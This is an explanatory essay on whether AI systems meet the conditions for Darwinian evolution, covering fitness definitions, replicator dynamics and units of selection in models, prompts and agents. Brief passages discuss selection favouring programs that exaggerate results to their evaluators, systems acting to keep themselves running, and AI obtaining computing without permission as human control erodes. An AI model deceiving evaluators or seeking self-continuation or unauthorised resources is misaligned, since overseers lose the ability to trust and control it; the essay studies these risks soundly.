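# Evolution and fitness in artificial systems, and whether machines will evolve without limit

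## Natural selection, breeding and open-ended evolution: the basic ideas

Evolution by natural selection is change in a population that happens because some variants leave more copies or offspring than others, and the offspring resemble their parents. Charles Darwin proposed it to explain plants and animals. Computer scientists have deliberately put populations of programs through a similar process for decades, and speculation about machines that evolve by themselves is older still. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich trace it to the novelist Samuel Butler, who predicted in 1863 that machines would one day hold supremacy over the world. The subject is less fanciful now, because an AI model is a file that its holder can copy and alter, and some AI programs rewrite their own code.

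### Lewontin's three conditions

The usual statement of what natural selection requires comes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls it perhaps the most commonly cited one. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three principles, which he later reworded. In plain terms they are:

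1. Variation: the individuals in a population differ in their form, their workings or their behaviour.
2. Heredity: offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated individuals.
3. Differences in reproduction: different variants leave different numbers of offspring.

(In the 1970 version, parents and offspring had to correlate in reproductive success itself. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* notes, Lewontin's 1978 version asks for resemblance in traits instead.)

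The conditions use biological terms, such as "physiologies" in one version and "species" in another, but none of them mentions genes or requires that the individuals be alive. Lewontin noted that a population would evolve whether offspring resembled their parents through genes or through culture, and that any entities that vary, reproduce and pass on their differences may evolve. One of his examples took place in a test tube, where the biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues mixed the building blocks of RNA with an enzyme that copies RNA, and added a single RNA molecule as a template. Copying errors produced mutants, some of which copied faster than the original and became more common in the mixture. One mutant resisted a chemical that interferes with the copying. With the chemical present, the mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original every 4.1 minutes. Without the chemical,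 both doubled every minute.

The mutation helped in one mixture and made no difference in the other, so it makes little sense to ask how fit a variant is without naming an environment. Fitness here means a variant's expected success in leaving copies or descendants, though philosophers disagree over the exact definition. It is not a goal of the variant, since an RNA molecule has no goals.

The third condition needs a qualification, because Lewontin's wording requires only that the variants leave different numbers of offspring. It would be met even if one variant left more offspring only because a fire happened to destroy the carriers of the other. Most evolutionary theorists call such accidents drift, as Godfrey-Smith explains in a textbook chapter, *Evolution and Natural Selection*. They use "selection" only when the difference in reproduction depends on the difference between the variants.

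### Two versions of a program

Suppose a program exists in two versions, A and B, with 100 copies of each. Every month, each copy of A produces three new copies and each copy of B produces two, and users then delete the old ones. A spreads faster because it is a smaller download. The versions differ, the copies are exact, and the difference in copying depends on the difference between the versions, so all three conditions hold.

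Write $p$ for A's share of the population, and $W_A$ and $W_B$ for the number of new copies that each version leaves. A's share a month later is

$$p' = \frac{pW_A}{pW_A + (1-p)W_B}$$

Biologists call this rule the replicator dynamics. In the first month it gives $(0.5 \times 3)/(0.5 \times 3 + 0.5 \times 2) = 0.6$. Four months look like this:

| Month | Copies of A | Copies of B | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
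| 0 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 1 | 300 | 200 | 60% |
| 2 | 900 | 400 | 69.2% |
| 3 | 2,700 | 800 | 77.1% |
| 4 | 8,100 | 1,600 | 83.5% |

The ratio of A to B grows by half every month, and A passes 99 percent in the twelfth.

B grows from 100 copies to 1,600 even as its share falls from a half to about a sixth. Natural selection doesn't require scarcity. Lewontin illustrated this with two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they need, one of which divides faster. Scarcity does change the number of copies. If the available computers have room for only 200 copies and discard the surplus at random, A's expected share is the same as before, but B falls to about 33 copies by the fourth month.

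The result also depends on whether users keep the old copies. If they do, each copy of A becomes four in a month and each copy of B becomes three, so A's share after four months is 76 percent instead of 83.5 percent.

Errors in copying can stop the change altogether. Suppose that a faulty installer turns one in six of A's new copies into B. The 100 copies of A then yield 250 of A and 50 of B, the 100 copies of B yield 200 of B, and the next month starts with 250 of each. There is variation, copies mostly resemble their originals, A reproduces faster than B, and the shares stay where they were. Godfrey-Smith makes the same point with a population of large and small organisms. The Price equation, a more general description of evolutionary change, separates the two effects:

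$$\Delta \bar{Z} = \mathrm{Cov}(Z, W) + E_W(\Delta Z)$$

$Z$ is the trait, here 1 for a copy of A and 0 for a copy of B, so its average is A's share. $W$ is the number of descendants divided by the population's average, here 1.2 for A and 0.8 for B. The first term measures how much the trait and the number of descendants vary together, and is +0.1. The second is the average change in the trait from parent to descendant, weighted by how many descendants each parent has. It is zero when copying is exact, so A's share rises from 0.5 to 0.6, as in the table, and it is −0.1 with the faulty installer.

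So Lewontin's conditions are not quite sufficient for change, nor are they quite necessary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a counterexample in which two variants leave the same average number of offspring, but the population still evolves because one reproduces twice as fast. The conditions are still a good guide to where selection is likely, and most of the argument about AI starts from them.

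### Breeding, and tuning a single design

Darwin wrote that he chose the term "Natural Selection" "in order to mark its relation to man's power of selection". A pigeon breeder decides which birds will mate. In the wild, some birds leave more offspring than others without anyone selecting them, because they are better at avoiding predators, finding food and competing with rivals.

Breeding nevertheless meets all three of Lewontin's conditions, because the breeder's choice makes reproduction depend on the birds' traits. Unlike in the wild, a person sets the criterion of success and controls who reproduces. Programmers do the same in an evolutionary algorithm. They write a fitness function, which gives each candidate program a score. The computer then ranks the candidates, discards, for example, the lowest-scoring 80 percent, copies the rest with small random changes and repeats the cycle. Fitness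 itself is a program's success in leaving copies, and the score affects it only because the programmer has made copying depend on the score.

In 2026 the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels applied this distinction to "evolvable AI", their term for AI systems whose components, learning rules and deployment can undergo Darwinian evolution. In their paper's abstract, which appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, they contrast two scenarios. In the breeder scenario, humans set the selection criteria and control which AI systems reproduce. In the ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment, human control erodes, and whatever spreads best persists.

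Researchers disagree about how much safety the breeder scenario offers. Boudry and Friederich stress that breeding is directed by people with foresight, who can select for docility if they want to. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answer that breeders of very complex AI systems will have to judge them by their behaviour, and that behavioural tests are bad at revealing rare catastrophic failures.

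An engineer who tunes an engine repeatedly adjusts and measures a single design. This differs from evolution because nothing reproduces and there is no population whose make-up could change. Both methods can be used on an artificial neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Tuning computes which small change to each weight would reduce a single network's errors, makes those changes and repeats. Evolution might make a hundred randomly altered copies of the network, test them and copy the best ten. *Born to Learn* (2017), a survey of the field, recounts that researchers who evolved neural networks long treated evolution as an alternative to learning rules for finding good weights. The boundary between the methods is not perfectly sharp, because a search that keeps one design, tries one random change at a time and retains whichever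 version scores better is the smallest possible evolutionary algorithm.

### Evolution, improvement and learning

In the two-version example, A need not be the better program. It would take over just as quickly if it were a smaller download because its developer left out the security checks, or if it spread by pestering its users to send it to their friends. Godfrey-Smith observes that in both Darwin's account and Lewontin's, local, short-term advantage drives the change, with no tendency to progress and no foresight. According to Boudry and Friederich, many people who made early predictions about machine evolution missed this. They thought natural selection drove life towards ever greater perfection, so machines looked like the obvious next stage. Programs also often improve without any selection among variants, as when a company fixes a fault in its only program.

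Learning is a change in one individual during its lifetime, whereas evolution is a change in the make-up of a population over generations. If a dog learns to open a gate, its puppies are not born knowing how. In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao of MIT separate learning that affects only the learner's own performance from learning whose results pass to its descendants. The first kind can still help evolution, for instance by keeping alive individuals whose inherited behaviour is only nearly right. The second is called Lamarckian inheritance, after the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck. It isn't part of ordinary animal genetics, but it is routine in software, because a copy of a trained program contains the results of the training. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a news release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research on the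 paper by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, includes it among the reasons why AI could evolve faster than living things.

### How AI models are made, copied and improved

The AI models behind today's chatbots are neural networks, and large ones have many billions of weights. A developer starts with random weights and trains the model on a large body of text. The computer repeatedly compares the model's prediction of the next fragment of text with the actual one and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The finished weights are stored in a file that can be copied exactly. To make a variant, a developer can train a copy further on a smaller set of examples (fine-tuning) or merge the weights of two models to produce a descendant with two parents. A prompt, a set of written instructions, changes what a model does without changing its weights, and people copy good prompts from one another.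 An agent is a model together with software that lets it act, typically with a prompt, some tools and a memory. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* describes agents that revise all of these, and in some cases their weights. The unit of selection, which is biologists' term for the thing whose differing reproduction drives evolutionary change, could therefore be the weights, the prompt or the whole agent.

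Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems design or improve their successors. Lo and Zhao define it as a system improving itself and then using the improved version to make further improvements. One of their examples is the Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), in which agents modify their own code, test the resulting variants and keep the successful changes for later generations. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* uses a stricter definition, which requires the system to also get better at improving itself, and reports that most self-improvement loops so far have levelled off quickly. Recursive self-improvement need not involve natural selection. A lone system that rewrites itself, without copies or rivals, is closer to the engineer with one engine. Selection occurs when variants coexist and some leave more successors than others. The new variants then come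 from design or learning instead of random mutation. Lewontin's conditions allow this directed variation because they do not require variation to be random.

### Open-ended evolution

The population of two program versions soon stops evolving, because once A makes up nearly all of it there is almost nothing left to select. The botanist Hugo de Vries, whom Godfrey-Smith quotes, concluded from cases like this that natural selection is "only a sieve", which can sort variants but never create them. This is true of a single round, but over many rounds selection also affects which new variants are likely to arise. Once A is common, there are far more copies of it in which a further useful change could occur, including changes that would be useless in B.

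Open-ended evolution is evolution that never stops producing new adaptive forms. Endless change is not enough, because a population can cycle among the same few variants forever. Researchers are still working out how to test for open-endedness.

The example of A and B leaves open four questions about real machines. The first is what fitness means for a machine. The example counted the copies that each version leaves, but for a real AI model it isn't obvious whether a download, a running session or a fine-tuned descendant should count as a copy. The second is when selection acts on AI systems at all. The example assumed that the three conditions hold, but for actual systems that depends on who copies them and why. The third is how fast selection would work on real machines, and whether it would be faster than human evolution. The speed of the takeover in the example followed from two invented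 copying rates. The fourth is whether evolution among machines would eventually stop, as it had to in the example with only two versions, or go on producing new forms without limit.

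## What fitness means for a machine

In the example of the two program versions, every copy of A left exactly three new copies a month. The actual number of new copies, the expected number and A's growth rate were therefore the same, so "fitness" could refer to any of them. For a real AI model these can differ, and philosophers of biology have argued since the 1970s about which one is fitness.

The philosopher Elliott Sober recounts in *The Two Faces of Fitness* (2001) that biologists first used "fitness" to mean an organism's vigour, or how well it suited its surroundings. They widened the meaning when they saw that selection acts on fertility as well as survival. In the simple modern definition, an organism's fitness is its probability of reaching adulthood multiplied by the number of offspring an adult can expect to have. If half of a company's candidate models pass its release tests,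 and a released model leaves four descendants on average, a candidate's fitness is 0.5 × 4 = 2. A model that would pass every test but that nobody is allowed to copy has a fitness of zero.

### Actual copies and expected copies

Realised fitness is the number of offspring that something actually has. If developers make 40 fine-tuned versions of an AI model, its realised fitness is 40. This is easy to measure, but the philosophers Grant Ramsey and Charles Pence, in *Fitness*, think it has an arguably fatal flaw. Biologists say that one type of organism out-reproduced another because it was fitter. If fitness is just the number of offspring, they are saying only that the organisms with more offspring had more offspring. Ramsey and Pence cite this objection in an 1879 book by Samuel Butler, the novelist who predicted the supremacy of machines, and note that creationists still use it.

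Realised fitness also makes it impossible to tell selection from luck. Suppose a website offers the same model under two names, and one gets ten times as many downloads because a celebrity happened to mention it. Its realised fitness is ten times as high, although the files are identical.

Robert Brandon in 1978, and Susan Mills and John Beatty in 1979, proposed a solution called the propensity interpretation. On this view, fitness is a disposition to reproduce, and the number of offspring is only its usual result. A grain of salt is soluble even if it never touches water, and an animal can be fit even if lightning kills it before it breeds. "Fitter organisms tend to leave more offspring" then connects a cause with its effect and can fail in a particular case. The disposition can be measured by the expected number of offspring, which is the average of the possible numbers weighted by their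 probabilities. In one of Sober's examples, an organism has a probability of 0.5 of having no offspring, 0.25 of one, 0.125 of two and 0.125 of three, so its expected number is 0.875.

The disposition is hard to measure. As Ramsey and Pence point out, a biologist would have to watch a large number of similar organisms in similar environments. With software, anyone who has the file can start a thousand exact copies of an agent under the same conditions and count the descendants. But a company releases a model only once, among particular rivals and at particular prices, and can't rerun the release to find out how much of the result was luck.

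### A cause, or a summary of what happened

Other philosophers deny that fitness, as the mathematics uses it, causes anything. Walsh, Lewens and Ariew (2002) argued in *The Trials of Life* that explanations by natural selection appeal to a population's statistical structure, not to the causes of its change. In *Four Pillars of Statisticalism*, a later statement of this view, Walsh, Ariew and Matthen (2017) distinguish two things that biologists call fitness. One is an individual's propensity to survive and reproduce, which they accept as a cause. The other is the growth rate of a type, such as all the copies of version A, which the equations of population change use. They regard changes in the shares of types as a by-product of individual births and deaths. They compare this to two particles moving apart in a box. When one bounces off the wall, the pair's centre of mass changes course even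 though nothing has pushed it.

Walsh, Ariew and Matthen say that equations of this kind apply to any system in which persistent types grow at different rates, including investment portfolios and business practices. AI models meet this condition whether or not they are much like organisms.

A less welcome consequence is that whether selection has occurred depends on how one describes the population. In an example from Walsh, Ariew and Matthen, a population starts with ten individuals of each of two types. Type H leaves six offspring in a warm year and four in a cool one, and type T does the reverse. Six of the next eight years are warm, so H grows from half the population to about 84 percent. One can say that H was fitter in most years and selection favoured it, or that the types are equally fit on average and H was lucky with the weather. According to Walsh, Ariew and Matthen, there is no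 fact about which description is right apart from the model that an investigator chooses. The same would be true of a large AI model that spreads when computing is cheap and a small one that spreads when it is expensive.

One of the main arguments for the statistical view is that an organism's fitness seems to depend on the size of its population. Sober imagines four cows in the corners of a large pasture. Two always have two calves. The other two each toss a coin to decide between one calf and three. Each pair can expect four calves, but the coin-tossers can expect only about 48 percent of the next generation. An extra calf enlarges the herd as well as the pair's own count, so it raises the pair's share by less than a missing calf lowers it. This disadvantage shrinks as the herd grows. The coin-tossers' prospects therefore seem to depend on how many other cows there are, even if they never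 meet them, and it is hard to see how the size of the herd could be part of a cow's own disposition.

Ramsey (2026), in *Much Ado About 'N'othing*, replies that this confuses a type's share with its numbers. If a jar holds mostly pennies and a few dimes, and someone adds one of each every day, the dimes' share rises even though both coins increase by the same number. The cows' expected number of calves doesn't depend on the herd. The distinction seems right, and it is a useful warning about AI models too, since a rare model that gains a thousand copies a month will gain share on a common one that also gains a thousand. Ramsey's reply doesn't refute the statistical view, which has other arguments for it, as Ramsey acknowledges.

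### Why long-run growth follows the geometric mean

The average can mislead even when one counts only numbers. Suppose that the copies of one program triple in one period and fall to a fifth in the next, over and over. The arithmetic mean of 3 and 0.2 is 1.6, which looks like growth of 60 percent a period. The copies of another program increase by 10 percent every period. If both start with 1,000 copies, this is what happens:

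| Period | Alternating 3 and 0.2 | Steady 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 3,000 | 1,100 |
| 2 | 600 | 1,210 |
| 3 | 1,800 | 1,331 |
| 4 | 360 | 1,464 |
| 10 | 78 | 2,594 |

A program that loses four fifths of its copies needs a fivefold increase to recover, and it only gets a threefold one. Every two periods multiply its numbers by 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. The steady multiplier with the same effect is the square root of 0.6, or about 0.77. In general, if a lineage starts with $N_0$ copies and multiplies by $w_1, w_2, \ldots, w_n$ in successive periods, it ends with

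$$N_n = N_0\, w_1 w_2 \cdots w_n = N_0\, G^n, \qquad G = (w_1 w_2 \cdots w_n)^{1/n}$$

$G$ is the geometric mean. The lineage grows in the long run if $G$ is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1, whatever the arithmetic mean is.

The same thing happens, more confusingly, when good and bad periods come at random. Sober takes an example from a 1969 paper by Lewontin and Dan Cohen. Each year, a population has a 90 percent chance of multiplying by 1.1 and a 10 percent chance of multiplying by 0.3. Its expected size grows by 2 percent a year, but the geometric mean of its yearly growth factor is about 0.97, so it is almost certain to die out. If one followed a very large number of these populations for a thousand years, almost all would disappear, while a very few would become huge and keep the average up. Sober concludes that the expected number of offspring is not always the right definition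 of fitness.

The geometric mean applies when a good or bad period affects all the members of a type together. If each member's luck is independent, good and bad outcomes largely cancel within a period, and the arithmetic mean predicts growth well in a large population. Copies of an AI model probably share much of their luck, since they have the same weights and often the same provider. A fault in the weights is present in every copy, and a company that withdraws a model from its servers removes every copy there at once. A model with a million copies may therefore be less secure than it would be if their luck were independent.

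Ramsey thinks many philosophers have wrongly concluded that variability itself lowers fitness because they compare types with the same arithmetic mean. A type that multiplies by 1 and 4 in alternate periods grows just as fast in the long run as one that always doubles, because both have a geometric mean of 2. By the same reasoning, the number of copies of the first program in the table falls because its geometric mean is 0.77, and a program that lost 23 percent of its copies every period would decline just as fast in the long run. Ramsey and Sober agree on the arithmetic and disagree only about whether to call variability a component of fitness.

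Fitness can also depend on how many generations ahead we look. Sober uses R. A. Fisher's theory of the sex ratio to show that looking only one generation ahead may not be enough. A mother with ten daughters and a mother with five daughters and five sons have the same number of children, but they may have different numbers of grandchildren. Similarly, one AI model might have a hundred fine-tuned versions that nobody develops further, while another has three that each become the basis for a hundred more. Sober sees no need to choose between short-term and long-term fitness, since one baby can be more likely to reach age 20 and another more likely to reach 60.

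### Systems that last without leaving copies

All of these measures give a fitness of zero to a system that never has descendants. A bank's payment program that has run on the same mainframe for thirty years, repaired by programmers but never copied, would score zero even though it has outlasted most of the software of its time.

Some philosophers would call it fit. Frédéric Bouchard and Alex Rosenberg, whose 2004 proposal Ramsey and Pence describe, consider one organism fitter than another in an environment if its traits do more to solve the "design problems" that the environment sets. This leaves open how to measure success. In *Causal Processes, Fitness, and the Differential Persistence of Lineages* (2008), Bouchard suggests comparing how long lineages persist. He had in mind clonal plants, colonial organisms and ecosystems. The biologist W. Ford Doolittle has extended the idea to clades,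 whole branches of the tree of life, which can outlast one another but have no offspring.

Persistence can change a population. Imagine a hundred banks, each with its own payment program. Every ten years, they scrap the half of the programs that are hardest to maintain. After twenty years, the remaining 25 are easier to maintain than the original hundred were on average. But nothing replaces the scrapped programs, so the process soon runs out of programs. It is only a sieve, as de Vries said of natural selection, because the survivors don't multiply and so give no extra opportunities for further useful changes. Critics therefore doubt that persistence alone can build complex adaptations. The programmers can keep improving the survivors, but then the improvement comes from the programmers. If they write new programs modelled on the survivors, the design has started to reproduce, and one can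 count its offspring in the ordinary way.

### When the score comes before the copying

In evolutionary computation, a fitness function scores a program before the program has left any copies. The charge that "survival of the fittest" is circular therefore doesn't arise. Organisms in the wild receive no such score, so biologists estimate their fitness from their traits or from how their relatives have fared.

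A program's reproductive fitness depends on both its score and the rule for copying. Suppose four programs score 90, 80, 50 and 10, and the next generation has room for four. If the computer makes two copies of each of the top two, the program that scored 50 gets no copies, so its fitness is zero. If the computer instead fills each place by a random draw, with each program's chance proportional to its score, the same program has a fitness of 4 × 50/230, or about 0.87 expected copies.

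Kenneth Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, defines fitness for AI systems that design their own successors. Harris assumes that humans can't control which successors a program proposes but can decide which of them to run. A program's fitness is then "the amount of computational resource humans choose to allocate to each program's descendants". Humans might base this choice on how well the program does some other job, or on their own judgement, for instance after talking to the program or testing the successors it designed. A program that crashes before it produces a successor gets nothing for that run, and one that can never produce a successor has a fitness of zero.

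Harris calls this a fitness function. Humans control it, as they do a programmer's score, but unlike the score it measures reproduction directly, without needing a further rule. It covers a single generation. Harris measures success over many generations with a separate quantity, the lineage exponent, which is a long-run geometric mean.

The definition also differs from ordinary ideas of success. A chatbot with a hundred million users has low fitness if its owner gives the next generation's computing to another model's descendants. The definition depends on humans controlling the computers. If AI systems obtained computing without permission, one could still measure how much their descendants used, but humans would no longer have chosen that amount.

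### What to count for an AI model

Biologists also have trouble counting individuals. Ramsey and Pence remark that it is fairly obvious what counts as an individual among alligators or apple trees, but far from obvious among aphids or aspens. AI models raise the same problem as aspens. A data centre may run thousands of instances (separate running sessions) of a model from one set of weights, and it isn't clear whether they count as thousands of individuals or one.

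The choice can reverse a ranking, as in the invented figures below. Model P is a small model that anyone may download. Model Q is a large one that its company keeps on its own servers. Model R is an old research model whose inventors published the design.

| What one counts | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored copies of the weights | 400,000 | 60 | 3,000 |
| Instances running now | 9,000 | 50,000 | 20 |
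| Users | 300,000 | 80 million | 500 |
| Fine-tuned descendants | 2,500 | 12 | 700 |
| Later models that reuse the design | 2 | 1 | 40 |

Q ranks first in users and running instances, and last on every other measure. P ranks first in stored copies and fine-tuned descendants, and R ranks first only in reuse of its design.

Some of these counts are better measures of fitness than others. Users are part of a model's environment rather than copies of it, and they affect its fitness only if their use of it leads someone to make more copies or successors. A running instance is a copy in a sense, but most instances answer some requests and then stop without leaving anything behind, and the next one starts from the same stored file. Stored copies can be copied again, although many may sit unused on a disk. Fine-tuned descendants come closest to biological offspring, because they inherit most of their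 weights from the parent, differ from it a little and can have descendants themselves.

If engineers build a new model to the design of an existing model, R, and train it from random weights, it inherits R's design but none of R's weights. The new model is therefore an offspring of the design but not of the weights. We have to decide what we take to be evolving before we can count its offspring, a problem biologists know as the unit of selection.

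The right choice of what to count depends on the question. Someone who wants to know which weights will be common next year should count copies of weights, while someone who wants to know which design will shape future models should count reuse. Switching between the two measures partway through an argument is a mistake, for instance by taking Q's 80 million users as evidence that Q's descendants will take over.

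### Fitness without wishes or usefulness

A machine can have high fitness without wanting to survive. A font that comes with every new computer has an enormous number of copies, but it doesn't want them. Most copying of AI models likewise happens because people find them useful or cheap. Selection could favour a system that acts to keep itself running, if that led to more copies. Evidence of this would have to come from the system's behaviour, since a model that spread because it was free could have the same fitness. Harris avoids attributing intentions to the programs in his model, on the grounds that a program's successors follow mechanically from its code and the computer it runs on. Whether anything could matter to a machine is a separate philosophical question.

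High fitness also does not make a machine useful to its owner. The bank's payment program is useful but has no descendants, and a less useful program can be fitter when people allocate computing according to how useful each program seems. Suppose one program does work worth 5 points and its evaluators score it correctly. Another does work worth 4 points but exaggerates its results, and the evaluators give it 6. The second program gets more computing for its descendants. In Harris's model, if deceiving the evaluators adds to fitness on top of real ability, evolution selects for both. He suggests basing reproduction on objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computational task. This would remove the advantage of misleading a human judge, but a program that excels at the task may still be poor at the work its owner needs.

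## Which AI systems meet the conditions for natural selection

A variant's fitness matters to evolution only if the variant belongs to a population whose members reproduce at different rates, and many AI systems don't belong to one. For example, a company that retrains its only chatbot every month changes the product without creating a population, so the chatbot does not meet Lewontin's three conditions. Many other things do, including pigeons and product lines, but the conditions can't be used to tell how much natural selection could achieve in each case. Godfrey-Smith (2009), in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, proposed treating a population's capacity to evolve by natural selection as a matter of degree.

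### Darwinian spaces

Godfrey-Smith calls a collection of things that vary, inherit and reproduce at different rates a Darwinian population. He gives each population a position in an imaginary "Darwinian space", according to how much it has of several properties. O'Connor (2012), in *Peter Godfrey-Smith, Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, a review of the book, lists five of them:

- Fidelity of heredity (H) is how closely offspring resemble their parents. If it is very low, copying errors destroy useful changes faster than they accumulate.
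- Abundance of variation (V) is how much the individuals differ.
- Smoothness of the fitness landscape (C, for continuity) is high if small changes to an individual make small changes to its fitness. If it is low, the population tends to get stuck, because no series of small improvements leads to a better form.
- Dependence on intrinsic character (S) is how far reproductive success results from what the individual is like. Burian (2010) gives an example of success that doesn't: lightning kills one twin before it can reproduce, and the other has many offspring.
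- Competition (α) is how far one individual's reproduction reduces that of others.

In the example of the two program versions, A and B did not compete while computers were plentiful, because an extra copy of A took nothing from B. Once the computers had room for only 200 copies, each extra copy of A left room for one fewer copy of B. *Defining Paradigm Darwinian Populations* (2022) argues that reproductive competition is a core attribute of the populations in which selection works most fully.

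Godfrey-Smith calls these populations paradigm cases. They can evolve new and useful structures, while minimal and marginal cases have less of what selection needs. Boudry and Friederich's marginal cases include empires, which grow at different rates but don't clearly have offspring. They also point out that AI differs from a paradigm case. Animals inherit from one or two parents and change in small steps, whereas AI developers borrow from any project they like and sometimes redesign a system from scratch. They think the most important difference is that intelligent agents direct the process.

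A population can also become less Darwinian over time, a change Godfrey-Smith calls "de-Darwinizing". The cells of an animal's body reproduce, but whether a cell has descendants in the next generation of animals depends mainly on whether it is in the germ line, which produces eggs and sperm. A cell's own qualities make little difference, so S is low. The running instances of a chatbot are in a similar position, since nothing from a session is passed on unless the company later trains on the conversation.

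These properties are hard to measure. O'Connor imagines one population with a moderately smooth fitness landscape and another whose landscape is half flat and half rugged. The two might have the same average smoothness but would evolve differently. Godfrey-Smith accepts rough scores of "high" and "low", and calls the space a heuristic device. O'Connor replies that even these scores would not distinguish the two populations, though she still finds the framework useful as a broad overview.

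### Replicators and the things that carry them

To place a system in Darwinian space, we first have to know what its population consists of. In the 1970s, the biologist Richard Dawkins argued that genes are the real units of selection, because an organism lasts for only one generation, while a gene can persist for a very long time as copies. He called things that get copied replicators, and the organisms that carry them vehicles. The philosopher David Hull preferred the word "interactor" for something that interacts as a whole with its environment and so affects which replicators get copied.

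A file of weights fits the description of a replicator quite well, and a running agent fits that of an interactor. Users judge the agent by what it does, and their judgement affects whether anyone copies the weights. But an agent carries several replicators that can be separated. A developer can keep the prompt and replace the model, or the reverse, whereas an animal's genes can normally be passed on only if the animal reproduces.

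There are at least six candidates for the unit of selection in AI:

- Weights are the easiest to trace, because the copying is exact and a fine-tuned model normally has a single parent.
- Code is just as easy to copy, but programmers often combine pieces from many projects.
- Prompts are short enough for people to rewrite from memory, so it can be hard to tell a descendant from an independent invention.
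- Training data can carry a model's habits to a successor. A developer who trains a new model on text written by an old one may reproduce some of the old one's behaviour without copying any weights.
- Design ideas spread through publications and conversation, and a new model may combine dozens of them. Godfrey-Smith notes that all talk of heritability and fitness requires knowing which individual is the parent of which, and here that is often unclear.
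- Firms vary and compete, but they don't ordinarily have offspring.

Several of these can evolve at once, at different speeds, and what helps one may not help another. A prompt that works with every model can remain in use after all the models it was written for have been retired.

Offspring needn't be exact copies of their parents, just as human children aren't. Bourrat (2019) discusses Godfrey-Smith's position that natural selection is possible even if nothing is "faithfully transmitted" and there are only degrees of similarity between individuals. A fine-tuned model may therefore be the offspring of another even if training has changed all its weights.

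Reproduction also doesn't require any material to pass from parent to child. In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues, 2011), a set of reviews of Godfrey-Smith's book, the philosopher Daniel Dennett imagines a couple who have their genomes sequenced. A computer program combines the two sequences as sexual reproduction would, a laboratory builds the resulting DNA, and a baby develops from it. Godfrey-Smith agreed that the baby would be the couple's offspring. He calls a parent that supplies the structure a "formal parent", as opposed to a "material parent". He and Dennett still disagree about whether biological inheritance is fundamentally a transfer of information, but copying a model over the internet would count as reproduction on either view.

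Running many copies of a model raises the question of whether it is reproducing or merely growing. The same question arises for strawberry plants, which send out runners that take root and can become separate plants. Biologists call each plant a ramet, and all the ramets from one seed a genet. Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Philosophy of Biology*, suggests that the answer may have to depend on context, since identical twins deserve two votes but perhaps form a single unit in another sense. Similarly, ten thousand running copies of the same weights could count as ten thousand agents for security purposes, but as one genet when tracing descent.

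Thinking in terms of replicators isn't always informative. Boudry and Friederich note that one could describe the genes of cocker spaniels as using floppy ears and soft fur to manipulate breeders. This adds nothing to the ordinary explanation that people breed such dogs because they like them. They think the replicator perspective is useful mainly when no intelligent agent is doing the selecting.

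### Six cases compared

The table applies the conditions to six kinds of system.

| Case | What reproduces | What varies | What offspring inherit | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient training of one model | Nothing | One set of weights, over time | There are no offspring | The developer, who chooses the data and the measure of error |
| Population in an evolutionary algorithm | Candidate programs or networks | Code or weights | Most of the parent's code or weights | The programmer, through the fitness function and the copying rule |
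| Family of open models | Files of weights | Weights, languages, tasks, licences | Most of what the parent learned | Many developers, separately |
| Successive commercial models | Designs, code and data, and sometimes weights | Many features at once | Whatever the engineers keep | The company, with an eye on its customers |
| Agents that pass on prompts or memories | Text files | Instructions and notes | As much of the text as the successor receives | Users, developers or the agents |
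| Computer worms | The whole program | Usually nothing | Everything | Nobody, once the worm is loose |

Gradient training, the usual way of tuning a network's weights, produces a long series of versions, each overwriting the last. Because of this, a network that learns one task and then trains only on another usually loses its ability at the first, a well-known effect described in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (Erden, 2025). In a population, the old variant could survive alongside the new one. If a developer trains twenty networks and keeps the best, the developer has selected among variants, but only once. If the developer then makes twenty altered copies of the best network and repeats the procedure, the networks become a Darwinian population.

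An evolutionary algorithm meets the conditions because the programmer builds them in. The programmer also chooses much of the population's position in Darwinian space. A lower mutation rate raises the fidelity of heredity, and a fixed number of places for the next generation creates competition. Smoothness is harder to arrange. Changing one character in a program's code can stop it from running, whereas a tiny change to one of a network's million weights usually makes little difference.

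Successive commercial models are a more doubtful case. OpenAI's engineers designed GPT-5, and the company decided to release it. As Boudry and Friederich observe, GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself. Products still compete, and they accept that many markets satisfy Lewontin's minimal conditions, since products vary, descend from earlier products and succeed or fail with consumers. But when companies adopt each other's improvements, lines of descent mix, and a useful feature can spread without the product that introduced it leaving any more successors. Few major models exist at any time, so chance can also have a large effect.

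The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey instead classes today's large language models as systems with "persistence without descent" in *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), because developers retrain and update them, and they accumulate improvements without reproducing independently. This makes a series of commercial models more like one organism that keeps learning than like a family. Either description is reasonable, depending on whether a new version counts as a new individual, but the series is a poor example of natural selection under both.

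When agents pass on text, the process is closer to cultural evolution. *Cognition spaces* (2026) describes memes, the ideas and habits that spread from person to person, as passive replicators. For most of history, memes could exist only in human minds and institutions. A prompt is also passive, because a person or an agent has to copy it.

Suppose an agent writes a summary of its memory for its successor, and each summary preserves 80 percent of the details in the last one. After ten generations, about 11 percent of the original details remain. This could prevent the agents from accumulating useful knowledge, unless each generation rediscovers it or the summaries preserve the most valuable details. Copying the whole file would solve the problem. The agents could then add what they learned, which would be Lamarckian inheritance, and read the notes of agents that aren't their ancestors. Selection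 would depend on whether some notes lead to more copies than others.

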